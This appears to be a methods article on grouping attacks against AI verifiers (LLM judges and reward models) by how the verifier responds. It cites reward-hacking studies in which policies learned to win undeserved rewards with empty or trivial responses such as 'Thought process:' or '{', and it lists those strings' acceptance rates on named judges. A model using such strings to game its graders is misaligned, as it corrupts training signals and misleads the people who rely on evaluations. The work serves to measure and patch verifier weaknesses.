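# Grouping attacks on AI verifiers by how the verifier responds

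## Verifiers, attacks on them, and why wording is a poor guide

A verifier is a model that scores or accepts the output of another model. Developers use verifiers when human graders would be too slow or expensive and a fixed rule would be too crude. A short program can check that two integers match, for example, but it cannot easily tell whether a paragraph answers a question about economics. Verifiers give some inputs scores they do not deserve. Researchers have collected many such inputs and usually sort them by their wording, but they can also be sorted by how the verifier responds.

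### What a verifier does

Some verifiers are LLM judges, general-purpose language models instructed to grade. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes samples and a context (instructions, criteria, worked examples) and returns a score, a ranking or a choice. Other verifiers are reward models, which developers train specifically for scoring.

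Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds on the same job in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The verifier receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and returns YES if the response matches the reference and NO otherwise. One of their judges was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open chat model. One of their reward models was Multi-sub RM, which is about a tenth of that size. Its developers had fine-tuned it on 160,000 responses graded by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In evaluation, each YES raises the tested model's benchmark score. In reinforcement learning, each YES becomes a reward of 1 and each NO becomes 0, and training makes rewarded responses more likely.

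The algorithm has no information about correctness apart from that reward, so an undeserved YES reinforces a response as much as a deserved one. Zhao and colleagues saw this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy, which is the model being trained, shortened its responses to fewer than 30 tokens and eventually produced only openers such as "Thought process:", which the Qwen judge kept accepting.

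In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) worked out which verifier errors a policy finds first. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each problem, compares each reward with the group's average and shifts the policy towards the responses that beat it. An error can grow only if the policy sometimes produces a pattern that the verifier wrongly accepts. If the pattern makes up a share *p* of the *N* responses in a training step, and the verifier accepts it at rate *f*, it earns an average of *N × p × f* rewards per step, which they call exposure. With 256 responses per step, a pattern with a 2% share and 60% acceptance earns about three undeserved rewards. These rewards make the pattern more common, so it earns more in later steps.

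Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in 12 of their 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Every case came from hard problems, where legitimate successes are rare, so an undeserved reward stands out from its group and counts for about 2.6 times as much as on easy problems. A major limitation is that they had to plant the patterns in the policy beforehand, because the original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Three control runs without planting showed no exploitation. The policy was also small, with 1.5 billion parameters. Training therefore tends to find a verifier's errors, but only those the policy is likely enough to trigger.

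### Attack, patch and mechanism

An attack is an input that a verifier wrongly accepts or scores too high, whether a person wrote it or a policy produced it by chance. An attack's false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the verifier accepts it as correct.

A patch is any change meant to stop an attack, from a filtering rule to further training. In adversarial training, developers collect attacks, label them as failures and train the verifier on them. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had a language model write reasoned answers, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it NO. They added these examples to the 160,000 used to train Multi-sub RM and trained a new verifier, Master-RM-7B, from the same base model. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the average false-positive rate over ten empty responses was 5.2% for Multi-sub RM and 0.7% for Master-RM-7B.

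A false-positive rate does not show an attack's mechanism, meaning how the attack causes the undeserved score. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted the same ten empty responses on an average of 87.6% of GSM8K problems (grade-school arithmetic). When Zhao and colleagues deleted the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, the rate fell to zero. So on arithmetic the attack depends on the question, although the experiment does not show how. On NaturalReasoning the same deletion lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so some of the false positives there must have another cause.

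### How people sort attacks today

Much of the practice of grouping attacks comes from red-teaming, in which testers look for prompts that get a chat model or an AI agent to break its rules. Those prompts target a different kind of system from a verifier, but the grouping methods are the same.

One method starts from text embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar content end up close together. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A clustering algorithm then forms the groups, and the standard choice is k-means. The analyst picks a number of groups *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres, assigns each text to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total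 squared distance between texts and their centres. The algorithm returns *k* groups even if the data contain more or fewer kinds of text. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports an example that used features from a model's gradients instead of wording, where k-means with *k* fixed at two did worse once the data split three ways.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) groups text attacks using methods closely related to k-means that do not fix the number of clusters in advance. It describes a public competition in which participants sent 1.8 million prompts to 22 AI models acting as agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The researchers embedded the successful single-turn prompts, linked prompts aimed at different forbidden behaviours when their similarity exceeded 0.9, and treated each connected set as a cluster. To examine a single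 behaviour more closely, they used DBSCAN, which finds dense regions, and judged that its clusters "roughly correspond" to attack strategies.

The other method uses a language model to label each prompt's strategy. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)*, Morasso, Halimi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS 120B a set of cards, each with a short description of a strategy, two examples and a one-sentence rationale, and had it classify every successful prompt. By this count, an older search method relied heavily on role-play, while their own method used a more even mix of strategies. Some prompts matched no card, so the count depends on which strategies the cards cover.

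Similar labels exist for attacks on judges. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) sorts short strings that flip a judge's verdict into nine classes, called attack mechanisms. A simple rule assigns each string a class based on its text, and two language models given written definitions reproduced the classes almost perfectly (a kappa of about 0.93, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). This agreement is good evidence that the classes are easy to recognise, but it is no evidence that strings in the same class affect the judge in the same way, because the labelling didn't use the judge's response to each string.

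The categories also do not settle how many attacks there are. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of the literature on attacks against language models, counts 2,521 attack groups one way and 507 types another, and describes its top-level categories as "design choices, not natural kinds". *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, does separate two sets of labels, one for the attacker's procedure and one for the model failure it exploits.

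### Two ways to miscount

Counting clusters or labels can underestimate how many weaknesses a verifier has, because similarly worded attacks may use different weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues sort their ten empty responses into non-word symbols and reasoning openers. The table gives the false-positive rates, in per cent, of four of these responses on General-Verifier, a reward model built to check answers.

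| Response | Label | Multi-subject RLVR | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a blank space | symbol | 26.7 | 28.6 | 53.4 | 66.8 | 50.5 |
| "." | symbol | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| "Thought process:" | opener | 17.3 | 26.7 | 37.9 | 55.2 | 87.0 |
| "Solution" | opener | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Each label groups an attack that works with one that hardly ever does. A single scale from weak to strong cannot account for the difference between "Solution" and "Thought process:". "Solution" is weaker on some verifiers, but on the MATH problems GPT-4o accepted it 35.9% of the time and "Thought process:" 22.3%. This reversal does not prove that the two have separate mechanisms. Lyu and colleagues met the same problem with 14 families that they defined by text. The false-positive rate of a single string differed from its family's average by up to 67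 percentage points, so they measured individual strings instead of families.

The count can also be too high, because differently worded attacks may exploit the same weakness. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acting as the judge, accepted each of the ten empty responses between 77% and 91% of the time. The ten include a comma, an English sentence and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, which an embedding model probably wouldn't group together. Deleting the question reduced the acceptance rate to zero for all ten. This suggests a single weakness, a tendency to say YES to a response with no content, which a list sorted by wording would count several times.

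Comparing the wording of attacks with embeddings is still a reasonable way to find more attacks of a known sort, though not necessarily to count weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues searched for new attacks among phrases whose embeddings lie close to known ones, and found that "mental process" fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 21.1% for "Thought process:".

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. Earlier red-teaming methods rewarded an attacker model for prompts whose embeddings lay far apart. Wang and colleagues object that prompts with distant embeddings need not differ in attack style or risk. They instead reward the attacker for filling a grid of risk categories (violent crimes, privacy and so on) and attack styles (role play, slang). They report 27.63% better coverage of the grid than earlier methods, though some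 improvement should be expected because their method was trained to fill it. Their objection seems right, but it also applies to their own grid. Style and risk describe how a prompt is written and what it is meant to elicit, so two prompts in different cells may still succeed for the same reason.

### Why the count matters

Developers use these counts to decide when a verifier is safe to train against. But if a hundred attacks in the adversarial training set are all rewordings of one attack, the training may have fixed only one weakness in the verifier. Testing on another hundred rewordings would not reveal the remaining weaknesses, but training a policy against the verifier would. When Lyu and colleagues repeated earlier runs with a rule that rejected the previously successful pattern, another pattern took over, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later in runs of 300 steps.

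It is hard to guess from an attack's wording how well a patch against it will protect against other attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) measured the rank correlation between the amount of adversarial training reward models received and their robustness to word substitutions. The correlation was 0.72 for training on HotFlip, a method that picks token changes by following the model's gradients, but 0.09 for training on paraphrases, although paraphrasing and word substitution both reword a text.

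Better evidence has to come from the verifier's behaviour, starting with its scores. General-Verifier scores a blank space and a full stop differently, even if they share a label. A second source is how often each attack succeeds on different verifiers, which makes up the attack's response profile. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems and the opener "Thought process:" on 3.2%, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted symbols and openers almost equally on GSM8K. Attacks with similar success rates on one verifier can therefore have very different rates on another. The third source is the effect of a patch. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. We can also check whether a patch for one attack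 stops others that it didn't target. Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM-7B on opening sentences and no bare symbols, yet its false-positive rate for a blank space on NaturalReasoning was 0.1%, compared with 11.5% for Multi-sub RM.

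## Building a response profile and clustering it

Grouping attacks by response starts with a matrix in which each row is an attack and each column is a verifier under a particular condition, such as with the question deleted from its prompt. Each cell records how well the attack worked on that verifier under that condition. A row is the attack's response profile, and attacks with similar profiles form a response group. Clustering software produces groups from any matrix, so judgement is needed mainly in deciding what the cells contain, how to compare the columns and what counts as similar.

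### Filling the cells

For a verifier that answers YES or NO, each entry is usually the false-positive rate. Lyu and colleagues filled in such a matrix for 14 attacks and seven judges by running every attack on the same 471 maths problems. If a judge's true rate for an attack is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 471), or 2.3 percentage points, so an entry can be four points off by chance.

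For a reward model, which returns a number, the better entry is the score gain, which is the score of a text with the attack minus the score of the same text without it, averaged over many texts. Subtracting is necessary because a good essay would score well even without the attack. Many judges can also give a graded result. A language-model judge assigns a probability to the word YES before it prints a verdict, and if the developer exposes that probability, the analyst can average it instead of counting verdicts. Another graded entry is the number of edits an attacker needs to flip the verdict.

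### Putting the columns on one scale

Score gains from two reward models are rarely in the same units, since one model may score from −10 to 10 and another from 0 to 1. Psychologists had the same problem with test batteries, and *Assessing similarity between profiles* (Cronbach and Gleser, 1953) lists non-comparable units among the general difficulties of comparing people's score profiles. The common fix is to subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. For reward models, it is probably better to divide by the standard deviation of the model's scores on unattacked responses, because that unit does not change when someone adds an attack to the matrix.

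False-positive rates already share a scale, and standardising them can exaggerate trivial differences. In Lyu and colleagues' matrix, the judge xVerify-0.5B-I accepted each attack on at most two of the 471 problems (0.4%). Dividing that column by its standard deviation would make the difference between zero and two acceptances count about as much as the difference between 0% and 85% on another judge. A column like this has almost no information about which attacks are alike, so the analyst should leave it out.

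### Choosing a distance

The measure that Cronbach and Gleser present adds up the squared differences between corresponding scores. For two attacks *a* and *b* tested on *k* verifiers, it splits into three parts:

*D²* = *k*(*m*ₐ − *m*_b)² + *k*(*s*ₐ − *s*_b)² + 2*k* *s*ₐ *s*_b (1 − *r*)

Here *m* is the mean of an attack's row, which is the attack's strength, *s* is the row's standard deviation, and *r* is the correlation between the two rows. The distance therefore combines differences in the attacks' strength, in how much their results vary between verifiers, and in which verifiers they work on. When some attacks succeed 80% of the time and others 10%, the strength term is usually much larger than the other two.

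An analyst who cares only about which verifiers an attack works on can use 1 − *r* as the distance instead. This distance ignores the attack's overall strength, but it is unreliable for an attack with nearly the same success rate on every verifier, because the correlation then depends mostly on chance. As Cronbach and Gleser advise for profiles in general, two profiles are similar only with respect to stated dimensions, and a similarity index is meaningful only in comparison with other pairs.

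### Forming the groups

With a few dozen attacks, hierarchical clustering is easier to inspect than k-means. Each attack starts as its own group. The algorithm merges the two closest groups, recalculates the distances, and repeats until one group remains. In the version called average linkage, the distance between two groups is the average distance between their members. The resulting tree shows the distance at which each merge happened. A large jump in that distance suggests where to cut the tree into groups, although the choice remains a judgement.

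### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They are the false-positive rates, in per cent, of four attacks on four verifiers.

| Attack | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 67 | 53 | 72 |
| B | 39 | 29 | 22 | 6 | 24 |
| C | 61 | 60 | 80 | 71 | 68 |
| D | 18 | 9 | 31 | 22 | 20 |
| Mean | 52 | 44 | 50 | 38 | 46 |

On the raw rates, B and D are the closest pair, at a distance of 34, followed by A and C at 41. The two resulting groups are about 99 apart, so the tree has an obvious cut, which separates the two strong attacks from the two weak ones.

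Double centring subtracts the row mean and the column mean from each cell and adds back the overall mean, which is 46 here. For attack A on V1 this gives 90 − 72 − 52 + 46 = 12, so A does 12 points better on V1 than expected from A's strength and V1's leniency.

| Attack | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | −9 | −11 |
| B | 9 | 7 | −6 | −10 |
| C | −13 | −6 | 8 | 11 |
| D | −8 | −9 | 7 | 10 |

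The distance between A and B falls from 96 to 4, and the distance between C and D falls from 96 to 6. A and C stay 40 apart. The groups are now A with B and C with D, so each attack is paired with a different one than before.

The raw grouping is useful for deciding which attacks to worry about first. The centred grouping is better for finding attacks that a single patch might stop, because B could be a weaker form of A that works on the same verifiers for the same reason. This is a guess until someone patches a verifier against one attack and tests whether the other still works.

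In this example, all the change came from subtracting the row means. Subtracting a column mean doesn't change the distance between two attacks, since both lose the same amount on that verifier, but it does change correlations. A verifier that is lenient towards everything raises every row in the same column, which makes all the attacks look more alike than they are.

### Why pass/fail data group attacks by strength

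Suppose an analyst records only whether each attack succeeds on each verifier more than half the time. In the example, A and C then pass on all four verifiers and B and D fail on all four, so the attacks can only be grouped by strength. Rounding the rates to pass or fail has removed the differences between verifiers, so double centring just turns every cell to zero.

Real data are usually less extreme, but pass/fail results still tend to group attacks of equal strength together. Psychologists have known about the equivalent problem with test questions since the 1940s. Bond (1994), in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, recounts how it misled J. P. Guilford, an expert on perception. In 1941 Guilford analysed ten subtests of a pitch-discrimination test that differed only in the gap between the tones, from 30 cycles per second down to 0.5. He used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying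 abilities that would explain the correlations between scores. He found three factors, each tied to a different range of difficulty, and accepted them as three distinct abilities. Later that year George Ferguson explained that differences in difficulty appear as additional factors even without additional abilities. Bond reasonably finds this much more convincing than three separate kinds of hearing.

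The effect comes from how correlations work on pass/fail data. Imagine 20 verifiers that share one weakness to different degrees, and attacks that exploit it with different force. A weak attack fools the two most susceptible verifiers, and a strong one fools 18, including those two. Both results fit the same ranking of verifiers by susceptibility, yet the correlation between them (the phi coefficient) is only 0.11. Two weak attacks that fool the same two verifiers have a correlation of 1, as do two strong attacks that fail on the same two. A clustering algorithm will therefore separate weak attacks from strong ones, and an analyst may report two weaknesses where there is one.

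Tucker, Humphreys and Roznowski (1986), in *Comparative Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of Binary Items*, treat it as common knowledge in their field that even perfectly ordered items, where anyone who passes a hard item also passes every easier one, do not produce the correlations of a single factor. Items of similar difficulty are closely correlated, and items far apart in difficulty are not. Clustering such items gives bands of difficulty, which for attacks would be bands of strength.

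### Taking strength out

Double centring is the simplest remedy, but on percentages it can leave some of the artefact behind. Rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a strong attack has little room to improve on a lenient verifier and a weak one has little room to get worse on a strict verifier. Take two more invented attacks on three verifiers, with rates of 50%, 88% and 98% for the strong attack and 2%, 12% and 50% for the weak one. These differ only in strength if we measure success in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, because the strong attack is ahead by the same amount on every verifier. Yet double centring the percentages leaves the strong attack with −5, +9 and −5, and the weak attack with the reverse. Strong attacks would still cluster together. Converting to log-odds before centring leaves zeros, as it should. (In the example with four attacks, log-odds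 and percentages give the same groups.)

The log-odds of a 0% acceptance rate are infinite, so in some of their statistical models Lyu and colleagues replaced the rate *k*/*n*, for *k* acceptances out of *n* problems, with (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). This makes the log-odds finite, but small chance differences near zero still look large. With 471 problems, the gap between no acceptances and one is 1.1 log-odds units, the same as the gap between 50% and 75%.

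An item response model avoids this by working with the counts and giving less weight to uninformative cells. Psychologists developed these models to separate a person's ability from a question's difficulty. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, apply a standard one to language models that answer exam questions. In their version, the expected rate of success of model *i* on question *j* is

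1 / (1 + exp(−1.702 *a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

To apply the model to attacks, let *θ*ᵢ be the susceptibility of verifier *i*. Then *b*ⱼ is the susceptibility at which attack *j* works half the time, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply its success rate rises with susceptibility. The analyst fits the model, subtracts the expected success rate from the observed one for each verifier and attack, and clusters the attacks by these residuals. Attacks whose residuals rise and fall together across verifiers have something in common besides strength.

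Fitting this model requires more verifiers than most studies have. A matrix of 14 attacks and seven verifiers has 98 cells, and the model has 33 free parameters (two per attack and one per verifier, less two that fix the scale). Takayama and Shimizu found in simulations that the error in the question parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of distinct models. They warn that querying the same model again reduces noise without adding an independent respondent. If most of the attacks in a matrix exploit one weakness, the model will treat vulnerability to that weakness as general susceptibility, and the largest real group may not appear in the residuals.

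Recording graded outcomes instead of right-or-wrong results can make estimates more precise without more data. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations with 100 models and 100 questions, using the probability each model gave to the correct answer recovered the true parameters more precisely than using right-or-wrong results. Starting from 100 models with right-or-wrong results, adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the error in the question parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong results. The size of this benefit depends on how much noise the researchers chose to put in the simulated probabilities. In real exam data, the average probability of the correct answer was also systematically lower than the share of correct answers, so an analyst should be careful about using probabilities from one verifier alongside verdicts from another.

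If only pass/fail data exist, the traditional remedy is the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each pass or fail comes from a hidden continuous quantity crossing a threshold and estimates the correlation between the hidden quantities. Tucker and colleagues point out that the resulting table of correlations is often one that no real set of measurements could produce, and that the error of each correlation depends heavily on how difficult the items are. Both problems get worse as the difficulties spread out. Tucker and colleagues also used simulations to compare five methods for telling whether a test measures one ability or several, and the most accurate method overall did substantially better when the items had similar difficulties. Their smaller samples had 125 simulated people. A matrix of attacks usually has far fewer verifiers than that, and its attacks can range from almost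 never succeeding to almost always succeeding.

With any of these methods, the analyst can check which groups would appear if attacks differed only in strength. A note attached to Bond's article recommends the same kind of check for test items. For attacks, the analyst estimates the strengths and susceptibilities, generates artificial matrices from those estimates alone, and clusters them in the same way as the real data. Groups in the real data deserve attention only if they are clearly tighter than those in the artificial data.

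### Resampling problems and verifiers

A group can also be an accident of the particular problems or verifiers in the study. To check whether it depends on the problems, the analyst draws a new set of the same size at random from the original problems, with replacement, then recalculates every cell and clusters again. After a thousand repetitions, the score for each pair of attacks is the share of repetitions in which both were in the same group. Within each repetition, every attack should get the same draw of problems, because an easy or confusing problem may affect many attacks at once.

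Lyu and colleagues used a similar test to decide which experiments were worth running. They wanted pairs of attacks for which two rival predictions clearly disagreed, and required the disagreement to hold in at least 90% of 2,000 resamples. The disagreement held in only 55% to 66% of resamples for one planned pair, so they replaced it.

The choice of verifiers is usually the bigger concern, because a study may have hundreds of problems but only a handful of verifiers. Lyu and colleagues' rates for "{" and "Thought process:" show how much one verifier can matter.

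| Judge | "{" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69 | 86 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7 | 3.2 |

The correlation between the two attacks is 0.91 over the first three judges, high enough to group them, but adding the fourth judge lowers it to −0.07. Resampling the 471 problems would not reveal this dependence on the choice of judges, because the rates on each judge are fairly precise. With so few verifiers, it is best to repeat the clustering with each one left out in turn and report which groups remain.

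When verifiers are left out to test whether a group holds, related ones need to be left out together. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so the two may share weaknesses, and counting them as independent makes a group look better supported than it is. In exam data, Takayama and Shimizu found that many models derived from Mistral, an open model, had a recognisable pattern of answers in one subject. They caution that their error estimates assume independent models, and that related models can violate this assumption.

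Clusters that are stable under resampling may still group attacks by strength. In the worked example, the strong attacks are almost 50 points ahead of the weak ones on average, so nearly any resample would reproduce the raw groups. The analyst has to deal with strength before resampling.

### An early precedent in image recognition

Researchers grouped attacks on image classifiers by their effects before anyone did so for language-model verifiers. These attacks make small changes to a picture so that a network misclassifies it. In *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning*, Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues (2021) built a system called DeClaW to identify which attack method had altered a given picture. They recorded the values in one of the last layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images. They summarised these values in 176 features,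 such as how many were unusually low compared with those from normal images. A second network then learned to identify the attack method from the features.

Some methods left traces too similar for the second network to tell apart, so the researchers merged them. Two methods joined the same cluster if the network misclassified one as the other more often than a threshold, which the paper gives as 10%, 20% or 25% in different places. Merging was transitive, so if the network confused method 1 with method 2 and method 2 with method 3, all three ended up together, even if it never confused 1 with 3. Merging reduced one set of twenty attack classes to ten clusters. In the main experiment, it reduced eleven methods to six clusters and raised average classification accuracy by 21%. Much of that rise is automatic, because the most common errors no longer count once the methods are merged.

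The clusters did not match how the attacks work, so the verifier's response added information beyond the attacks' design. The largest cluster contained six methods, including Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which follow the network's gradients, and the Square attack, which searches randomly without using them. Two versions of Auto-PGD that differ only in the quantity they maximise landed in separate clusters.

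The clustering could not show what caused the similarity. Two attacks might share a cluster because they exploit the same weakness in the classifier, because they make equally small changes, or because the 176 features do not capture how they differ. The researchers hoped that their labels would lead to countermeasures for specific attacks, but they did not test whether a defence against one attack in a cluster stopped the others. They also studied only one network per dataset, so they could not check whether attacks that clustered together on one network would also do so on another trained on the same data.

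Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained a network directly on the changes that attacks had made to the pictures. It told 17 classes apart with 99.4% accuracy, and with 85% accuracy when given only estimates of those changes. They used different images, a different target network and only five attack methods, so this does not refute the 2021 clusters, but it does show that a detector with richer information may find almost no attacks to merge. Separating two attacks does not prove that they have different causes, since many of the 17 classes were the same method at four different sizes.

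### Errors in the success label

This method assumes that the cells are correct. Each cell depends on a person or program judging whether an attack succeeded, and any mistake carries over into the distances and the groups.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judging method can matter. They ran eight attacks on three chat models with 50 harmful requests and judged the replies in three ways. The targets weren't verifiers, but the matrix has the same form. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the reply back. This attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases under keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It succeeded in 2.7% under Qwen3-30B, a language model that scored whether the reply was specific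 and convincing. When the researchers read Vicuna's 50 selected replies, they found that 31 had translated the request into English instead of answering it.

Switching from keyword matching to Qwen3 scores moves attacks between groups. With keyword matching, the translation attack's profile is closest to that of PAIR, a method in which another model keeps rewriting the request. With Qwen3 scores, it is closest to that of the original requests with no attack. GCG, which adds a computer-generated string of tokens, and PAP, which rewrites the request persuasively, are 10 points apart under keyword matching and 67 under Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the Qwen3 evaluator independently, so its figures can't be treated as ground truth either. The number of attempts also differed between attacks, which affects all three sets of results.

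The damage from labelling errors depends on whether the error rates are the same for every attack. Suppose the labeller wrongly counts a share *α* of the failures as successes and misses a share *β* of the successes. A true rate *t* then appears as *α* + (1 − *α* − *β*)*t*. If *α* and *β* are the same everywhere, all the differences between attacks shrink equally and the groups stay the same. If *α* is high for one attack, its whole row rises. Centring removes the rise, but the differences within the row are still too small. With *α* at 0.9, at most a tenth of the real variation between verifiers remains. The worst case is an error that depends on both the attack and the model, such as one caused by a model's habit of translating requests. In the matrix, this error looks exactly like a real response pattern, and neither centring nor resampling removes it.

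Attacks on verifiers are often easier to label, because "{" is never the right answer to a maths problem. Labelling becomes difficult again when an attack alters a real answer, because someone must decide what score the answer deserved. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) shows how labels can mislead, although there they made judges seem too strict rather than too lenient. It labelled answers by whether they repeated a particular false claim, while the judges looked for any error. Reviewers examined 25 answers that a judge had flagged but that did not repeat the claim, and confirmed no false alarms. In 22 the judge had found a different, genuine error, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear.

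Even an accurate checker can create a false group if its mistakes are all of one kind. Lyu and colleagues found that their automatic answer checker agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 responses. In the other five, the answer was correct but lacked the box that the checker looks for. Their attack definitions kept such answers out of the results. Without that safeguard, attacks that remove the box from correct answers would all gain the same false successes in the matrix and look related. A random sample of all responses could easily miss this, so the analyst should check some successes and failures by hand for every attack. Nguyen and colleagues similarly advise validating an evaluator on several attacks, languages and response styles. They add that two evaluators can produce the same overall success rate while disagreeing about individual responses.

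## Comparing failures across versions of a verifier

An analyst can fill the columns of a response matrix with any available verifiers or with verifier variants, which are versions of one verifier that differ in a known way. Either choice can reveal that two attacks behave differently, but variants also help to explain why. If judges from two companies respond differently to an attack, the cause could be their training data, size, prompts or something else. If two variants differ only in their training data, any difference in their responses comes from the data or from chance.

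Two attacks separate under a change to the verifier if the change affects one more than the other. The analyst compares how far each attack's log-odds of success moved, because a change that makes the verifier stricter towards everything should lower both by roughly the same amount.

### The seven-judge audit

Lyu and colleagues chose their seven judges to cover a range of vulnerability rather than to isolate causes. They tested one attack string from each of 14 families, including bare symbols, random characters, instructions to the grader and several styles of claiming that the answer is correct. They chose the strings in advance, usually taking the most common one for each family in an earlier collection.

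Attacks in a family defined by wording can get very different responses from the same judge, so such a family is not a response group. As noted earlier, a single string's false-positive rate can differ from its family's average by 67 percentage points, which means at least one other member's rate must differ from that string's by at least as much. Such large gaps may be unusual, because Lyu and colleagues' predictions of which attacks a policy would exploit were only slightly worse when they replaced single strings with family averages.

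Their rates for "{" and "Thought process:" show how hard it is to interpret a mixed collection. This version of the earlier table adds the judges' settings and one more judge, Qwen3.8-27B, which was tested but left out of the seven. Rates are in per cent. A greedy judge always picks the most likely next token, and a sampling judge picks partly at random.

| Judge | Question in prompt | Decoding | "{" | "Thought process:" |
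|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | yes | sampling | 63 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | no | sampling | 13 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no | greedy | 69 | 86 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | no | greedy | 84.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | no | greedy | 0 | 1.5 |

Adding the fourth judge lowers the correlation between the two strings from 0.91 to −0.07, and adding the fifth raises it to 0.34. These figures illustrate how much the correlation depends on which judges are used, but they are not an estimate of how closely the attacks are related.

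Comparing individual judges is more informative. From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3.6, acceptance of "{" rises by 16 points while acceptance of "Thought process:" falls by 83 points. A single weakness cannot explain these rates, because if both strings exploited it, even to different degrees, a judge that accepted one more often would also accept the other more often. But the two judges differ in generation, size and numerical precision, and the comparison does not show which of these affected the rates.

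The first two judges look like a cleaner pair, since R1-Distill-Verifier is a fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek model. From the base model to the fine-tuned version, "{" gains 2.4 log-odds units and "Thought process:" gains 1.0. The difference between these gains is several times larger than chance would produce with 471 problems. Fine-tuning may have created a weakness to symbols in particular, but the prompts also differ. The fine-tuned judge's prompt contains the question and asks for a step-by-step explanation, while the base model's prompt does neither. Either the training or the prompt could therefore explain the difference, and running both models with both prompts would separate their effects.

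Qwen3.8-27B is missing from the seven because Lyu and colleagues wanted additional judges that accepted at least one string about 10% of the time. That was sensible for studying exploitation, which needs a judge that can be fooled, but it removes contrasts that are useful for grouping attacks. For example, with the same prompt and decoding, switching from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8 stopped the "{" attack from working but hardly affected the "Thought process:" attack.

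### Changing one thing at a time

A simple way to make another version of a verifier is to fine-tune the same model on the same data with a new random seed, which changes little more than the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. If two attacks consistently differ in which seeds they succeed on, at least one of them depends on something the training data don't determine, and they probably exploit different weaknesses. Training with several seeds also helps with other comparisons, because it shows how much verifiers differ by chance. Two verifiers trained on different data would differ somewhat even if the data had no effect, and an analyst with only one verifier per condition can't tell how much.

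Another option is to change the base model, the pretrained language model that a reward model is built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and settings. They then used each one to score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version ranked words about achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and words about relationships lower. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce it substantially. These runs used fixed seeds, so they do not show how much a new seed could change the gap, although ten publicly available reward models had the same split.

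Other biases depend more on fine-tuning. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that prefer one of two identical responses because of its prefix. The base models had different prefix preferences before training but similar ones afterwards. Changing the base model should therefore affect an attack that uses favoured words more than one that uses favoured prefixes. This prediction combines two studies of different models and would need a direct test. The base model and fine-tuning can also both affect the same bias. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that reward models lean slightly towards text from their own base model, and that training on preference data from Tulu, a family of open models, increases the preference for Tulu's text.

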